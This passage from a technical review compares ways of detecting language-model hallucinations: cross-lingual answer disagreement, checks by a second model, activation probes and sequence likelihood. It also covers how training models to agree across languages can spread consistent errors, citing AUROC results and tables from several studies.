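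Most of the 11-point gain on CLIKE probably came from using a better language rather than from combining many. When the model chose one language, a single attempt was right 70.6% of the time, close to the 72.3% for the vote across languages. The gain also depended on the language of the question. The cross-lingual vote raised accuracy from 53.3% to 72.1% for questions in Japanese, but only from 70.0% to 74.1% for questions in English. On ECLeKTic, accuracy on English questions was slightly lower with many languages (50.8%) than with repeated attempts in English (53.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

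The paper doesn't name the model behind these detailed results, and the results measure accuracy, not detection. A vote can become more accurate because it draws on languages in which the model knows more, even if disagreement is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No published study appears to compare the AUROC of cross-lingual disagreement alone with that of disagreement among the same number of answers in one language, so how much a second language adds to detection remains unmeasured.

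### Asking a second model

A different model is another possible source of independent answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama will have answered some of these questions correctly because it is much larger, so this doesn't prove that two models of equal ability would guess differently. The result is still useful for a detector because most of Qwen's self-consistent errors did not recur in Llama.

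Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the original probe. On self-consistent errors, AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A second model from a different family helped slightly more than one of similar size from the same family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.869 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

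A second model can also help when only the text of the answers is available. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first examined how much better repeated questioning could get at detecting hallucinations. They measured how strongly each of ten sampled answers implied each of the others, then trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from those measurements. The network's performance approximates the best that any method could achieve with this information. Existing methods already came close to it, so a more elaborate measure of how much the answers differ is unlikely to help much.

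Further improvement requires new information. The researchers added answers from a second model and measured how closely they matched the first model's. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. On trivia, even a weaker second model helped. Answers in another language would also be new information, but the study used only English, so it shows that improvement is possible without showing that translation would provide it.

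Disagreement between models can be useful even when it is a poor detector by itself. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ambiguous questions. Disagreement alone had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. Adding it to a score based on each model's own repeated answers raised the average from 0.716 to 0.753, although it slightly lowered the result for one model. A fair test of cross-lingual disagreement should therefore also combine it with repetition, because it could help even if it performs poorly alone.

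Checking every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation, whereas generating ten more answers from the first model in another language roughly doubles it, apart from translation and the extra tokens that some scripts need. To reduce the computation a second model requires, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues consult it only when the first model's answers are moderately inconsistent. Their system accepts answers that nearly all agree and flags those that vary widely. This kept 95% of the gain while avoiding 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model.

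The same two-stage procedure could save calls in a cross-lingual check, but it has a drawback that average AUROC does not reflect. Self-consistent errors pass the first stage because the answers agree, so the system never sends them to the second model or the second language, even though independent evidence would be most valuable for these errors. Checking a random sample of the stable answers would at least show how many errors the first stage lets through.

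Only Rowen directly compares a second language with a second model. Its language check scored slightly higher, but those scores don't measure detection alone.

### Detectors that need no second language

The alternatives that need the least computation use information the model already produces while answering in the user's language. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's activations to predict whether the model's answers were right, using only French questions, and then tested it in other languages. The table compares this probe with one trained in the test language and with sequence likelihood, the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training. All figures are AUROC on translated versions of real search questions.

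| Test language | Probe trained in French | Probe trained in the test language | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

These methods add almost no computation because they read values the model has already calculated. A cross-lingual check would have to improve on a likelihood score of about 0.8 to justify its extra calls on these questions. But Qwen3 answered only 12% to 26% of them correctly, so many errors may have been easy to spot. Its likelihood scores were also very poor as probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.56 to 0.62 in these three languages, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the French-trained probe.

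The probe's success in Spanish and Russian suggests that the model represents confidence similarly across languages, but the model may still be unsure about different questions in each one. If it is unsure about the same questions, comparing answers in a second language would partly duplicate what the probe already measures. Researchers could test this by checking whether cross-lingual disagreement still predicts errors among answers with the same probe score.

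Transfer between languages can also fail badly. Datta and colleagues trained a detector on English activations and applied it to questions about capitals asked in four other languages. Its average AUROC was 0.80 in English, but in the other languages it ranged from about 0.52 in Urdu to 0.62 in German. Training on all five languages raised the scores in those four to between 0.67 and 0.72, close to those of detectors trained separately for each language. The choice of layer may partly explain why these results differ from those of Kyriakou and colleagues. Datta and colleagues used the last layer, whereas Kyriakou and colleagues combined all layers and found the most useful information in the middle ones, which languages tend to share.

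Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found a similar pattern for English and Arabic. They tested six models on TruthfulQA, in English and in Arabic translation, and on a separate Arabic question set. The best detectors trained and tested in one language scored 0.83 on the English questions and 0.79 on their Arabic translations. For every model, detectors scored lower when they were trained in one language and tested in the other. On the separate Arabic questions, even detectors trained on that set scored between about 0.57 and 0.80, depending on the model.

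Their results on TruthfulQA are encouraging because many of its questions invite misconceptions that a model may repeat in every language. Activations might expose some errors that can't be found by asking again or by asking in another language. But each test set had only about 200 questions, and a detector trained on the same dataset may learn to recognise the kind of question the model tends to get wrong. These detectors also need labelled answers and access to activations, so most users of commercial models can't use them. Those users can realistically choose between sampling more answers in one language, asking in another language and asking another model.

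### Training models to agree

Developers increasingly train models to give the same answer in every language. This helps when Hindi and English speakers both get the right answer, but it can also spread an error from one language to others. Agreement between languages could therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) describes a method for training a model on its own answers from another language. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question about a culture several times in English and several times in the local language. The method treats the language whose answers are more similar to one another, on average, as the stronger one. It then selects the most central answer in that language, translates it and trains the model to give it in the weaker language, without checking against an outside source whether the answer is right.

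This raised the average score on English questions about 16 countries and regions from 53.6 to 58.9. Choosing the training answer at random gave 55.9, so consistency was a useful guide to quality. Scores in the local languages barely changed on average and fell in several low-resource ones, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training examples.

A self-consistent error would mislead the method, however. Suppose a model always wrongly gives Stiglitz's university as Buenos Aires in English, but gives La Plata in Spanish only seven times out of ten. The method would treat English as the stronger language and train the model to answer Buenos Aires in Spanish. Comparing the two languages would usually reveal a conflict before training, but not afterwards, because both would give the same wrong answer.

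*PolyFact* measured something close to this effect. One method it tested was direct consistency optimization (DCO), which Liu, Qi and colleagues developed in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) to make a model's answers to equivalent prompts more similar across languages. The table shows the share of questions on which the two models were consistently right or consistently wrong in all 12 languages, before and after DCO training.

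| Model | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Share of the two that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before | 1.7% | 1.5% | 53% |
| OLMo-2, after DCO | 6.4% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5, before | 5.3% | 1.7% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5, after DCO | 11.8% | 3.0% | 80% |

In this test, training for agreement across languages almost tripled consistent errors in OLMo-2 and raised them by about three quarters in Qwen-2.5. Comparing languages could not expose these errors if the wrong answers were the same in every language. But consistently right answers increased even more, so agreement became a slightly better sign that an answer was right.

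Rewarding right answers may avoid some of the harm. *PolyFact* also trained models with a reward for each correct answer and a bonus if all 12 were correct. In Qwen-2.5, this raised the share of consistently right questions by 2.4 points and left the consistently wrong share unchanged. But on a harder exam, it raised OLMo-2's consistently wrong share from 1.0% to 2.5%, while the consistently right share rose only from 3.8% to 4.0%. Scores on that exam move in steps of about a quarter of a point, which suggests it has some 400 questions, so about six more questions became consistently wrong.

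The type of question may matter too. On mathematics problems, *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* found that rewarding agreement without using correct answers also made models more accurate, especially in weaker languages. A model can reach the same mathematical result by several valid routes, but it can rely only on memory or outside evidence to identify which university a lawyer attended.

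The usual measure of progress can hide this problem because it counts only agreement, which also rises when a model becomes wrong in both languages. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by taking only the claims that the model judges correctly in English and counting how many it still judges correctly in another language. A cross-lingual detector's likelihood ratio needs to be measured again after any such training, because the detector may no longer flag errors it used to catch.
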